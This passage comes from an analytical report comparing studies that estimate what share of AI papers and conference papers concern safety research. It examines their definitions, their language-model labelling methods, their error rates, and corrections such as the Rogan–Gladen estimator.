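The new system can't explain the earlier drop, from 40% to 30%, which came before it. China's share was 12% in both of those releases, and Europe's barely moved, from 19% to 18%. The ten points went either to other countries or to papers with no country recorded, which ETO still includes in its totals. ETO wrote that among highly cited safety papers, American authors had slipped a couple of percentage points relative to Europeans, but in its two posts the American share of those papers fell from 58% to 44%, while the European share rose from 15% to 17%.

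### Citations

Safety papers get more citations than other AI papers. The average safety article had 33 citations in the first release and 28 in the second, while the average AI article had 16 in both. Multiplying these averages by the number of papers suggests that safety received about 5% of all citations to AI research from 2017 to 2022, twice its share of the papers. The advantage may be larger than it looks, because safety papers are newer on average and have had less time to collect citations.

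The third release gives no worldwide average, but safety articles average more citations than AI articles in all nine countries. The gap is wide in Japan (26.9 against 13.9) and narrow in the United Kingdom (37.8 against 34.2). A few highly cited papers can raise an average like this, though. The American papers among the most-cited tenth of safety research average 235 citations each, nearly five times the American average for all safety papers.

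### The 2% in policy arguments

The figure appears most prominently in the paper on extreme risks by Bengio and colleagues, which *Science* published in May 2024. They cited two sources for their estimate of 1–3%. Toner and Acharya's study of citation clusters had estimated less than 1%, and ETO's online tables gave 2%. Bengio and colleagues, who included Acharya, did not explain how they got 1–3% from these.

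They did not mention how broad ETO's definition is either. They write about powerful systems that act on their own and might escape human control, whereas ETO's count includes papers on bias in credit scoring and on image classifiers that fail in fog. The two overlap somewhat, since their list of research needs includes robustness, interpretability and reducing bias, but they want that research done for highly capable general systems, and ETO counts it for any system. By their definition, 1–3% is probably too high, and a narrower count would have strengthened their case. They also left out that safety's share of each year's papers had nearly doubled in five years, which would have weakened it.

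News reports varied in how accurately they described ETO's definition. Semafor said that ETO had chosen a broad definition, not one limited to existential risks. DailyAI listed ethics, robustness and governance among the topics counted, although ETO's definition excludes most policy research. DailyAI then illustrated the danger with a machine that improves itself beyond human intelligence, and concluded that universities, governments and companies should put more money and effort into safety.

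Semafor's writer concluded instead that politicians who care about safety would achieve more by funding basic AI research than by passing a comprehensive AI law. Thirty thousand papers also seemed to him like a lot for such a young technology, and he asked how many papers anyone had written on car safety before the Model T went on sale.

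## What share of papers at leading machine-learning conferences is about safety?

About 6% of the papers accepted at leading machine-learning conferences in 2025 were about safety in the narrow sense, up from about 1% in 2022. Two groups arrived at that figure in 2026 by giving a language model the title and abstract of every accepted paper. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), found a share that has stayed roughly flat since 2019, but it searched for keywords and counted a much broader category called responsible AI.

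### The AI Safety Research Tracker

The AI Safety Research Tracker, released in July 2026, used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese language model, to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. The model put each paper into one of four classes: safety of advanced systems; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It then assigned every safety paper one of 17 subjects and rated, on a seven-point scale, how central safety was to the paper.

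| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |
| All years | 2,328 | 55,794 | 4.2% |

NeurIPS meets at the end of the year, so the 2026 row covers only ICLR and ICML. Those two accepted almost as many papers in 2026 as all three conferences did in 2025. Safety papers make up a similar share at all three, so leaving out NeurIPS probably affects the number of papers much more than the percentage.

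The share grew 25-fold between 2019 and 2026, but the model found only nine safety papers in 2019. If it missed another nine that year, the true increase would be half as large. A few mistakes matter less from 2023 onwards, when the counts are larger, and the share still grew more than fivefold between 2023 and 2026.

The tracker's creators did not report precision or recall. They revised their instructions to the model to get classifications they considered fair, and published its reasoning for every safety paper online so that readers can dispute a label. They also wanted to score each paper's relevance to extreme risks, but found that language models do this badly and that even people can disagree. The tracker therefore counts a paper on a narrow flaw in one chatbot the same as a paper on losing control of AI.

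### Ten conferences, read twice

Silva and Oduro's count, published in November 2026, covers 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 at ten conferences. These are the tracker's three conferences; AAAI, a general AI conference; ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, which specialise in language processing; and FAccT, AIES and EAAMO, which specialise in ethics and society. The ethics conferences are small and account for only 2.5% of the papers.

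They classified the papers in two stages. First, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did a lenient screen, sorting the papers into safety, ethics, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. It put 3,172 papers in safety and 5,202 in ethics. Then another version of the same model read those papers' abstracts again, using a prompt of about 4,100 words that included worked examples of borderline cases. It rated the safety or ethics concern in each paper as a side note, one of several equal goals, or the main goal. Removing the papers where the concern was a side note left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. The second stage could record that a different class would fit a paper better, but it could not move the paper to that class.

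The rules for borderline papers affect the totals a great deal:

- An attack on an image classifier is reliability research, but an attack on a language model is safety research.
- Training a model without exposing personal data is ethics research, but extracting training data from a large language model is safety research.
- Explaining a decision to the person it affects is ethics research, but working out how models represent information is safety research, even in a toy model.

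Confirmed safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Ethics papers also rose, from 318 (4.6%) to 1,213 (6.0%), but more slowly, and safety overtook ethics in 2025. If ethics papers are counted as safety, the combined share is 5.1% for 2020 and 12.4% for 2025.

In 2025, the ten conferences together had only 69 more papers on safety than on ethics, so labelling mistakes could reverse the lead. But the seven conferences on machine learning and language processing had 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers, a gap that such mistakes are unlikely to explain.

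### Checks against a second model and a person

To test the labels, Silva and Oduro gave samples of papers and the same prompts to Gemma 4, a language model from Google. At the screening stage, Gemma and DeepSeek agreed on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics in 98% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, which counts as almost perfect agreement. Gemma would have kept 12.5% of all the papers, and DeepSeek kept 12.1%.

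The confirmation stage did worse. Its label is the one with 85% agreement but a kappa of only 0.46. Those two figures fit together only if chance would produce about 72% agreement:

(0.85 − 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.72) = 0.46

DeepSeek confirmed 77% of the screened papers, so for chance agreement to be that high, Gemma must have confirmed about 90%. Nearly all the disagreements must then have been about papers that Gemma kept and DeepSeek removed. The models probably ranked papers similarly, but Gemma had a lower threshold for keeping them. By Gemma's standard, the confirmed set would be nearly a fifth larger. Silva and Oduro also report a Gwet's AC1 of 0.79, a measure of agreement that falls less when one label dominates.

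One of the two authors then read the 124 papers on which the models disagreed about an important label. The author sided with DeepSeek on 29 of 34 disagreements about confirmation, which supports the stricter line, but on only 12 of 30 about screening. In the other 18, DeepSeek had kept papers it should have dropped, such as papers about "bias" in the statistical sense, which the confirmation stage is meant to remove.

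Nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, so the study has no estimate of precision or recall. The two models followed the same written definitions, so any mistake those definitions cause would appear in both sets of labels. The human check has a similar limit, because the author who did it used a guide that restated the prompts.

Silva and Oduro use the screened papers to argue that the growth is real. Each year, the share after confirmation was lower than the share after screening by a similar number of percentage points, so a lenient screen cannot have created the rise. This argument supports the rise in percentage points but not their claim of a 13-fold increase in share. The gap averages 1.4 points, and adding it to the confirmed shares gives screened shares of about 1.9% in 2020 and 7.8% in 2025, a fourfold increase. By these estimates, the confirmation stage removed about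 three in four of the screened safety papers in 2020 and fewer than one in five in 2025. The safest conclusion is that safety's share rose by about six percentage points, because the size of the multiple depends on the study's least reliable label.

### Comparing the two counts year by year

The yearly shares are very close. Silva and Oduro chart 2021 and 2022 without printing the counts, so the table combines those years.

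| Year | Tracker (three conferences) | Ten conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | – |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2021–2022 | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| 2026 | 8.3% | – |

This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the two studies share much of their material and method. The tracker's three conferences supply 40,885 of the 69,290 papers in the larger study, or 59%. Both studies used DeepSeek models and gave them only titles and abstracts. Their four classes are nearly identical, and all 17 of the tracker's safety subjects are among the 19 in the larger study. If DeepSeek's models tend to classify any paper about a misbehaving chatbot as safety research, both counts will be too high by a similar amount.

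Similar totals can also come from different sets of papers. In the tracker's data, adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022. In the larger study, more than half of the 34 safety papers from 2020 were about understanding models, mainly interpretability. The extra conferences might explain some of this difference, but the two groups probably also defined safety differently when the field was small.

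In both counts, the number of safety papers in 2024 grew to about 3.6 times its 2023 level, while the number of accepted papers grew by 35%, so safety's share multiplied by 2.7. Silva and Oduro link the increase to accounts of AI safety's rise within institutions in 2023. The timing also fits the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Authors submit papers months before a conference, so 2024 was the first year in which most of them had had time to complete a project on the new chatbots.

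Some of the jump could come from the definitions. If a researcher attacked image classifiers in 2021 and chatbots in 2024, the earlier papers would count as reliability and the later ones as safety, even if the researcher's methods and motives stayed the same. If this happened often, the reliability class should have shrunk as a share of all papers while safety grew. Neither group's write-up gives yearly counts for that class, so readers cannot tell how much of the growth is new interest in safety rather than old interests applied to new models.

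### What the safety papers are about

Each safety paper has one main subject in both datasets.

| Subject | What it covers | Tracker | Ten conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | What happens inside a model and why | 657 (28%) | 761 (35%) |
| Alignment training | Training models to follow human intentions and values | 457 (20%) | 398 (18%) |
| Red-teaming | Attacking a model to find its weaknesses | 286 (12%) | 422 (19%) |
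| Adversarial robustness | Making models withstand hostile inputs | 298 (13%) | 127 (6%) |
| Safeguards | Filters and other protections against misuse | 199 (9%) | 124 (6%) |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI on work that people struggle to judge | 164 (7%) | 113 (5%) |
| Harm and trustworthiness tests | General tests for harmful or unfair outputs | – | 91 (4%) |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Whether a model could help with, say, a cyberattack | 55 (2%) | 11 (0.5%) |
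| Monitoring | Watching a system for signs of trouble | 53 (2%) | 18 (0.8%) |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks from several AI systems interacting | 45 (2%) | 19 (0.9%) |
| Scheming and deception | Models that mislead people or hide their aims | 34 (1%) | 14 (0.6%) |
| Agent foundations | Mathematical theory of goal-directed systems | 27 (1%) | 37 (2%) |
| Policy and governance | Rules and institutions for advanced AI | 26 (1%) | 21 (1%) |
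| Auditing | Outside examination of AI systems | – | 13 (0.6%) |
| Control | Staying safe even if a model is working against its users | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| Strategy and forecasting | How AI may develop and how to prepare | 8 (0.3%) | 6 (0.3%) |
| Model organisms | Models deliberately given a flaw for study | 5 (0.2%) | 3 (0.1%) |
| Biological risk | Misuse of AI to cause biological harm | 3 (0.1%) | 1 (0.05%) |
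| AI welfare | Whether AI systems' own interests matter | 2 (0.1%) | 1 (0.05%) |

Interpretability is the largest safety subject in both sources, at 1.2% of all accepted papers in the tracker's data and 1.1% in the larger study. It has also grown much faster than the conferences. In the larger study, interpretability and monitoring together rose from 0.3% of all accepted papers in 2020 to about 2.1% in 2025. Their share of safety papers fell from 56% to 33% over the same period because other safety subjects grew even faster.

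The total therefore depends partly on counting general interpretability as safety. Researchers study the insides of models for many reasons, including curiosity and wanting to make models work better. Without interpretability, safety's share would fall from 4.2% to 3.0% in the tracker's data and from 3.1% to 2.1% in the larger study.

Most of the growth came from work on attacking, testing and constraining models, which includes red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards. Silva and Oduro found that this group rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. It accounts for about 760 of the roughly 1,250 additional safety papers in 2025 compared with 2020, and interpretability and monitoring account for about 400. Agent foundations fell from 18% to under 1% over the same period. The 2020 percentages are based on only 34 papers, so 18% is six papers.

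Very little of the research is directly about the catastrophes that worry many people in the field. In the larger study, only 28 papers are mainly about control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability tests or biological risk. That is 1.3% of safety papers and about one in 2,500 accepted papers. The tracker has 101 papers on these four subjects, or 4.3% of its safety papers. Its count may be higher because it includes 2026 and has no separate category for general harm tests.

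Silva and Oduro conclude that refereed safety research almost never covers the risks used to make the public case for safety. Their counts support only the narrower claim that few conference papers study catastrophic risks directly. A paper on making a model forget how to synthesise a pathogen might be labelled with alignment training as its main subject, for instance, and a paper on detecting lies might be labelled as interpretability. The counts therefore don't show how many authors had catastrophic risks in mind.

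### Who is behind the growth?

To identify the organisations and funders behind the safety papers, the tracker also searched each paper's first page and acknowledgements for names on its own list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then classified each match as an author's affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention.

About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers with an available full text had a link to someone on the list. Five of nine papers had one in 2019, compared with 150 of 954, or 16%, in 2026. The 2026 total is 954 instead of 999 because the creators could not retrieve 45 ICML papers whose titles had changed. Subtracting the 2026 figures from the totals shows that about a third of safety papers before 2026 had a link, which is a better baseline than the nine papers from 2019.

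So most of the growth seems to come from researchers outside the established safety community. Linked papers are still becoming more common in absolute terms, but more slowly than the rest. The creators estimate that their search missed about 10% of affiliations, which would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17%. The list of organisations could be a bigger problem. New organisations appear every year, and if the list leaves out many of the recent ones, the linked share will seem to fall faster than it did.

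Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers. The next most common philanthropic funders are the Long-Term Future Fund, with ten, and the Future of Life Institute, with eight. MATS, which pairs new safety researchers with mentors, led the most papers, with 48, and Mila, an academic AI institute in Montreal, led 46. However, the creators admit that they credited nonprofit organisations more generously than companies.

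The creators conclude that people who want to help the field should now focus less on increasing the number of papers and researchers and more on the quality and relevance of the work. This conclusion follows if the outside researchers would have written their papers anyway. But an acknowledgement records only direct support. A researcher with no link to the list may have chosen a topic because of a paper that a safety organisation funded five years earlier, and the data do not show how often this happens.

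### The harms that the narrow definition leaves out

Silva and Oduro counted safety papers as part of an argument about whom AI safety protects. Their narrow definition is based on company safety policies, which mostly require a developer to act when a model reaches a set level of danger in biological or chemical weapons, hacking or loss of control. Most of these policies have no such trigger for racial discrimination. The chipmaker NVIDIA is an exception, since its policy refers "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an ethics committee. The AI company Cohere's policy also covers discriminatory outcomes.

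They argue that these policies influence which tests people build, and that the tests influence which research gets funded and published. They interpret this through the work of Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican theorist who argued that Western thought treats the white middle-class man as if he stood for all of humanity. In their view, AI safety does something similar when it classes some harms as catastrophes and harms to Black people as mere bias.

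Before presenting their results, they set out three things they expected to find and what would count against each:

| Expectation | What they found |
|---|---|
| Research on racial harm stays away from the conferences where safety grows | 139 of 254 papers focused on race (55%) appeared at the three ethics conferences |
| Safety research rarely uses the evidence that has documented harm to Black people | 1.1% of safety papers used data from participants, 0.8% studied deployed systems and 0.4% included audits, against 9.8%, 4.8% and 4.9% of ethics papers |
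| Papers describe racial harm as bias, not as a safety problem | Only 3 of the 254 papers described it in the language of safety |

Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Just 11% of safety papers mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

Some of these results follow from the definitions. A paper on racial bias in a language model belongs to the ethics class unless it treats the bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models, so the safety class was bound to contain few papers about race. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and say they rely on measures that do not depend on the class label. But one of these measures, how often safety papers mention race, does depend on it. The 11% also results partly from the coding rules, which do not count catastrophic risk alone as harm to people.

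The wording used for racial harm is better evidence, because the model recorded it separately from the paper's class. It recorded safety language in only three cases, even though some of the papers are about harm caused by safety measures. Several papers found that alignment training, or filters for toxic language or hate speech, work badly for speakers of African American English. These papers described this as an ethics problem, so a developer who follows only the safety literature could easily miss it.

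Safety's share of papers was slightly higher at the ethics conferences (3.7%) than at the other seven (3.1%). The claim that safety research barely enters the ethics conferences is misleading because, although only 63 safety papers appeared there, these conferences accepted just 1,708 papers in total. Research focused on race, by contrast, is concentrated at the ethics conferences, where it made up 8.1% of papers, compared with 0.2% elsewhere.

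People who favour the narrow definition can reply that extinction would be worse than any other harm. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, saying that other issues would stop mattering once everyone was dead, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who considers the prospect of AI replacing humans a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Silva and Oduro answer that what counts as catastrophic depends on who defines it, and that severity does not distinguish catastrophe from bias.

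Their publication data cannot settle that dispute, which is about values and how likely extinction is. But the data weaken the argument that the narrow definition keeps researchers focused on the worst outcomes. Under that definition, 28 papers dealt directly with catastrophic risks, while 254 safety and ethics papers dealt with race. Including the race papers would raise safety's overall share in the larger study only from 3.1% to 3.5%.

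### Responsible AI in the AI Index

Stanford HAI defines responsible AI as the practices and governance meant to make AI systems safe, fair and beneficial and to ensure they work as intended. Its yearly count of responsible AI papers uses a keyword search and covers AAAI, ICML, ICLR, NeurIPS and the ethics conferences AIES and FAccT. The count divides the papers into four topics: security and safety, fairness and bias, transparency and explainability, and privacy and data governance.

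The AI Index gives a share for each conference but not for all six combined. The last column below is approximate because it divides the Index's counts by Silva and Oduro's numbers of accepted papers for the same conferences.

| Year | Responsible AI papers | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 329 | – |
| 2020 | 489 | 9.0% |
| 2021 | 644 | 10.3% |
| 2022 | 696 | 10.5% |
| 2023 | 992 | 11.6% |
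| 2024 | 1,278 | 10.9% |
| 2025 | 1,521 | 9.5% |

The number of papers more than quadrupled, but the conferences grew about as fast. At each of the four general conferences, the 2025 share was close to 8%, which Stanford HAI describes as flat since 2019. AAAI's share had been about 13% in 2024.

Security and safety was the largest topic in 2025, with 641 papers. Fairness had 462, transparency 405 and privacy 248, and a paper could belong to more than one topic. The security and safety count rose 89%, from 276 in 2023 to 521 in 2024, the year the two language-model counts also jumped. This count doesn't use DeepSeek or the definitions those two share, so it is stronger evidence for the jump than their agreement with each other. It also suggests a smaller jump, because part of the 89% rise came from the conferences growing by more than a third that year.

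In 2025, security and safety papers grew by 23% in the AI Index, more slowly than the conferences did, while the tracker's safety papers doubled. The choice of keywords probably explains some of the difference. Stanford HAI lists "interpretability" under transparency, so much of the tracker's largest subject falls outside security and safety. The transparency keywords also include "causality" and "audit", which can bring in papers that have little to do with understanding AI systems. Stanford HAI's keywords may also have missed recent work that goes by new names.

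The AI Index's country figures for 2024 and 2025 may not be comparable. The index lists 788 American papers and 322 Chinese papers in 2024, but 394 American and 812 Chinese in 2025. Stanford HAI calls this consistent with China's lead in AI publishing generally. But American output would have had to halve in a year when the total grew by 19%, and a change in how the compilers matched papers to countries seems at least as likely.

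The share of papers on responsible AI can stay flat while narrow safety research rises steeply. The broad category includes older work on robustness and explainability, which both language-model studies put in a separate class. If researchers moved from those topics to the safety of language models, the narrow share would rise while the broad share stayed about the same. The same pattern could appear if the keywords did not cover newer work, and the published figures do not distinguish between the two explanations.

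## Why do the estimates differ, and how far can they be trusted?

The estimates differ mostly because the studies define safety differently and examine different papers. Labelling errors add more uncertainty, especially where safety papers are rare. Counts from roughly the same years show how much the definition and the corpus matter:

| | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
| All AI research | about 3% (ETO, 2019–2024) | no estimate |
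| Leading conferences | about 10.6% (AI Index, 2020–2024) | 1.8% (Silva and Oduro, 2020–2024) |

The conference figures pool five years so that they cover about the same period as ETO's. At the conferences, the share under the narrow definition is about a sixth of the share under the broad one. Under a broad definition, the share in all AI research is less than a third of the share at the conferences. Both ratios are rough, because the AI Index uses keywords and counts privacy research, most of which ETO leaves out.

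Nobody has applied a narrow definition of safety to the whole AI literature. If the share of broadly defined safety papers that also meet a narrow definition were the same there as at the conferences, narrow safety papers would make up about 0.5% of AI research. The real figure may well be lower, since much of the literature applies ordinary models to medicine or engineering.

The choice of years can matter even more. Silva and Oduro put the share at 0.5% for 2020 and 6.4% for 2025, so two people can quote figures from the same study that differ by a factor of about 13.

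### Four papers under five sets of rules

The table shows which studies would count four typical papers as safety research:

| Paper about... | ETO | Toner and Acharya | Roytburg and Miller | AI Safety Research Tracker | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a medical image classifier | Yes | If its citation cluster qualifies | Yes, unless it is mainly a medical application | No (explainability) | No (explainability) |
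| Making credit scoring fair | Yes | No | No (ethics) | No (ethics) | No (ethics) |
| Adversarial examples for a vision model | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a keyword matches | Usually not | No (reliability) |
| Interpreting a language model | Yes | If its citation cluster qualifies | Yes | Yes | Yes |

ETO would count all four, while Silva and Oduro would count only one. ETO's *How we define AI safety* uses credit scoring as an example. Its annotators assume that the designers of a scoring algorithm do not want it to discriminate illegally, so they count racial bias in the scores as an unwanted side effect and research on preventing it as safety research.

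The tracker's entry for adversarial examples is uncertain. Its definition of safety research covers advanced systems, but adversarial robustness was its largest safety subject from 2020 to 2022, when few researchers were attacking language models. The tracker probably counted some papers on vision models despite this definition.

Silva and Oduro put robustness and explainability for ordinary models in a separate class so that general improvements in reliability would not count as safety. They acknowledge that older safety agendas include the same work.

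### A broader count at the conferences

Roytburg and Miller wanted to measure how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together, so they first had to identify safety papers and ethics papers. They gathered 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, including workshop papers, demonstrations and tutorials. NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2025 were not yet available.

The 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords came from surveys of the two fields. The safety list includes specialised terms such as "reward hacking" and "sandbagging", but also "testing" and "validation", which appear in all sorts of machine-learning papers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, then classified each paper that matched a keyword by whether its main contribution was to safety or ethics, based on the title and abstract.

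| Conferences | All papers | Matched a keyword | Kept by the language model | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language processing | 52,604 | 6,174 | 2,156 | 4.1% |
| NeurIPS | 15,407 | 1,970 | 1,038 | 6.7% |
| AAAI | 14,137 | 1,022 | 779 | 5.5% |
| ICLR | 10,599 | 613 | 602 | 5.7% |
| ICML | 7,979 | 449 | 406 | 5.1% |
| FAccT, AIES and SaTML | 1,603 | 1,518 | 1,461 | 91.1% |
| Total | 102,329 | 11,831 | 6,442 | 6.3% |

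(The keyword column adds up to 11,746, which is 85 short of the total that Roytburg and Miller give.)

The table shows how the choice of corpus affects the estimate when the method stays the same. FAccT, AIES and SaTML, which specialise in ethics, fairness and security, supply 1.6% of all the papers but 23% of those kept. Without these venues, the share of papers kept would be 4.9%.

The keyword search also gave different results at similar conferences. It matched 12.8% of papers at NeurIPS but only 5.8% at ICLR, and the language model then removed 47% of the NeurIPS matches and 2% of the ICLR ones. Missing abstracts cannot explain this, because Roytburg and Miller had abstracts for at least 94% of the papers at both conferences. They do not discuss the difference.

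To split the 6,442 papers, they went back to the keywords. Papers that matched only safety keywords became safety papers, and those that matched both lists became mixed:

| Group | Papers | Share of all 102,329 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 2,874 | 2.8% |
| Ethics | 2,959 | 2.9% |
| Mixed | 609 | 0.6% |

The split therefore depends on which list a word is in. "Explainability" is a safety keyword and "transparency" is an ethics keyword, so two papers on the same problem could end up in different groups.

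### What robustness and explainability add

Silva and Oduro looked up Roytburg and Miller's papers in their own data. Matching by title, they found 4,317 of the 5,446 papers from conferences that both studies cover. They then compared the two sets of labels, using their own lenient first-stage screening and a version of the other study's categories that lists explainability separately:

| Roytburg and Miller's category | Papers | Ethics | Safety | Reliability and explainability | General machine learning |
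|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The two studies mostly agree on which papers are about ethics, but not on which are about safety. Roytburg and Miller's safety and explainability categories together contain 2,226 papers. Based on the percentages above, Silva and Oduro class about 580 of these as safety and about 736 as reliability and explainability. Counting the second group as safety too would raise their number of safety papers from about 580 to about 1,316, or 2.3 times as many.

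That would still leave about 910 papers, or 41%. Silva and Oduro classify roughly 244 of them as ethics and 666 as general machine learning. They explain that papers in the general group use safety vocabulary in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning, where a system avoids relying on overoptimistic estimates. If they are right, Roytburg and Miller's filter let in several hundred irrelevant papers. But Silva and Oduro's model could have misclassified some of them, and no person has checked.

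The comparison also suggests that the broader study missed many papers that meet the narrow definition. Only about 678 of the 4,317 matched papers count as safety papers under Silva and Oduro's screening, but their stricter second stage confirmed 900 safety papers from 2020 to 2024 alone. At least 222 of those 900 are therefore missing from the matched set. Some may be missing because their titles changed, but the keyword search probably missed many of the others.

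### Correcting a share for labelling errors

A classifier's false-positive rate is the fraction of papers on other subjects that it wrongly flags as safety. The share of all papers that it flags is

flagged share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

and rearranging this gives the true share:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

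Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. In machine learning it is also called "Adjusted Classify and Count", as in *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts* (2020). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for results that a language model has labelled. None of the safety counts reports a share corrected this way.

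For ETO's usual figure of 2%, its published recall of 79.8% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the calculation is

(0.02 − 0.005) ÷ (0.798 − 0.005) = 0.019

or 1.9%. Other false-positive rates give quite different answers:

| False-positive rate | True share if the classifier flags 2% | True share if it flags 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.5% | 1.9% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| 1.5% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
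| 2% | 0% | 1.3% |

If the classifier wrongly flags one in a hundred of the other papers, about half of ETO's 2% is false positives. Errors in recall matter much less. With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the estimated true share is 1.9% if recall is 79.8% and 1.7% if recall is 90%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which is about estimating how much content breaks a platform's rules, also finds that false positives cause most of the error for rare categories.

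The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty arises because the study that measured the test's accuracy included only 32 women without HIV.

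### Why test results do not carry over

ETO publishes its classifier's precision but not its false-positive rate. Safety papers are far rarer in the literature than in ETO's validation set, which by itself would make the classifier's precision much lower on the literature than on that set.

But the validation set's papers on other subjects also differ from those in the wider literature. ETO's published scores imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 13% of them. At that rate it would flag more than 13% of all AI research, but it flags only 2% or 3%, so its false-positive rate in the literature must be far lower than in the validation set. This is probably because some of the validation papers came from safety-relevant conferences, where even papers on other subjects resemble safety research and are much harder to reject than, for example, a paper on detecting crop disease.

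Having non-safety papers that are easier to reject raises precision in the literature, but the rarity of safety papers lowers it, and nobody knows which effect is larger. If 2% of papers were flagged as safety research, the true share would be 1.3% at 50% precision and 2.3% at 90%.

Recall may not carry over either. Annotators read titles and abstracts, but ETO reports that about half the articles in its corpus have no abstract. The classifier also runs on articles with only an English title, and a title alone may not show that a paper is about safety. ETO does not give the proportion of AI articles without an abstract.

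Roytburg and Miller tested their keywords on 75 safety papers, 75 ethics papers and 75 unrelated papers from NeurIPS. The safety keywords found 91% of the safety papers and the ethics keywords found 80% of the ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were 41% and 56%. Those rates cannot apply to the corpus, because only 11.6% of its papers matched any keyword. Some of the false positives may have been ethics papers that matched safety keywords, or the reverse, but Roytburg and Miller do not report how many were.

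Their test of the language model is more useful because it used papers from the corpus. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and one agreed with 109 while the other agreed with 113. But the test measures only the second filter and leaves out every paper that the keywords had already missed.

ETO could measure its precision by having people read a random sample of the articles its classifier flagged. A sample of about 400 would give a margin of error of five percentage points or less. Recall would take more work to measure, because missed papers are rare among unflagged articles. If the true share is 2% and the classifier misses a fifth of safety papers, a random 1,000 unflagged articles would contain only about four that it missed. Until someone measures both, ETO's figures are compatible with a true share from about 1.3% to 3.8%, even if the false-positive rate is no higher than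 1%.

If a classifier's recall and false-positive rate stay the same, the share of papers it flags rises only when the true share does. A constant false-positive rate also makes relative growth look smaller than it is. Suppose that Silva and Oduro's method had a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.3% every year. Their rise from 0.5% to 6.4%, a factor of 13, would then correspond to a true rise from about 0.25% to 7.7%, a factor of about 30. For a rise to be false, the error rates must change over time, or the definition must treat old and new versions of the same work differently.

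### Did robustness research move into the safety category?

Silva and Oduro count attacks on language models as safety but attacks on vision models as reliability. A researcher who switched from studying attacks on vision models to studying attacks on language models would therefore add to the safety count, even though the subject was still attacks.

Moving robustness research from one category to another could explain at most about half of the rise. Over all six years, 549 of their safety papers were about red-teaming or adversarial robustness, the subjects this rule affects most. Even if all 549 dated from 2025 and none represented new interest in safety, the other 733 safety papers from that year would make up 3.6% of accepted papers, compared with 0.5% for all safety papers in 2020.

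Broad definitions avoid the problem because they count robustness research on any model. ETO's yearly safety share still rose in all nine countries with data, though by a smaller factor than the narrowly defined share at the conferences. The AI Index's share stayed roughly flat. Most of this evidence would fit a real but moderate increase in broad safety research and a large shift towards language models within it.

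Roytburg and Miller's yearly totals are less helpful because they combine safety and ethics, and only a chart separates the two by year. Roytburg and Miller kept 510 papers from 2020 and 1,871 from 2024, 3.7 times as many, while the number of papers at Silva and Oduro's ten conferences roughly doubled.

Adding the reliability and safety classes together for each year would test this explanation. If researchers had only moved from one class to the other, the combined share would stay flat. The tracker's creators have published their classification data, so anyone could try this for three of the conferences. A stricter test would be to change the instructions so that attacks on vision models and language models go in the same class, then rerun the classification.

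### Did authors adopt the vocabulary of safety?

Researchers may also have started to describe existing kinds of work as safety research because the subject had become popular. This could inflate all the recent counts, since their classifiers rely on titles and abstracts, where authors choose how to present their work.

Most of the growth came from researchers with no link to established safety organisations, which is what one would expect whether they had become interested in the problems or had only borrowed the vocabulary. Silva and Oduro point out that safety papers became "more committed" as the field grew, citing the larger proportion that their second stage confirmed in later years. This doesn't show which explanation is right, because the second stage used the same abstracts, and rewriting an abstract around safety makes a paper look more committed.

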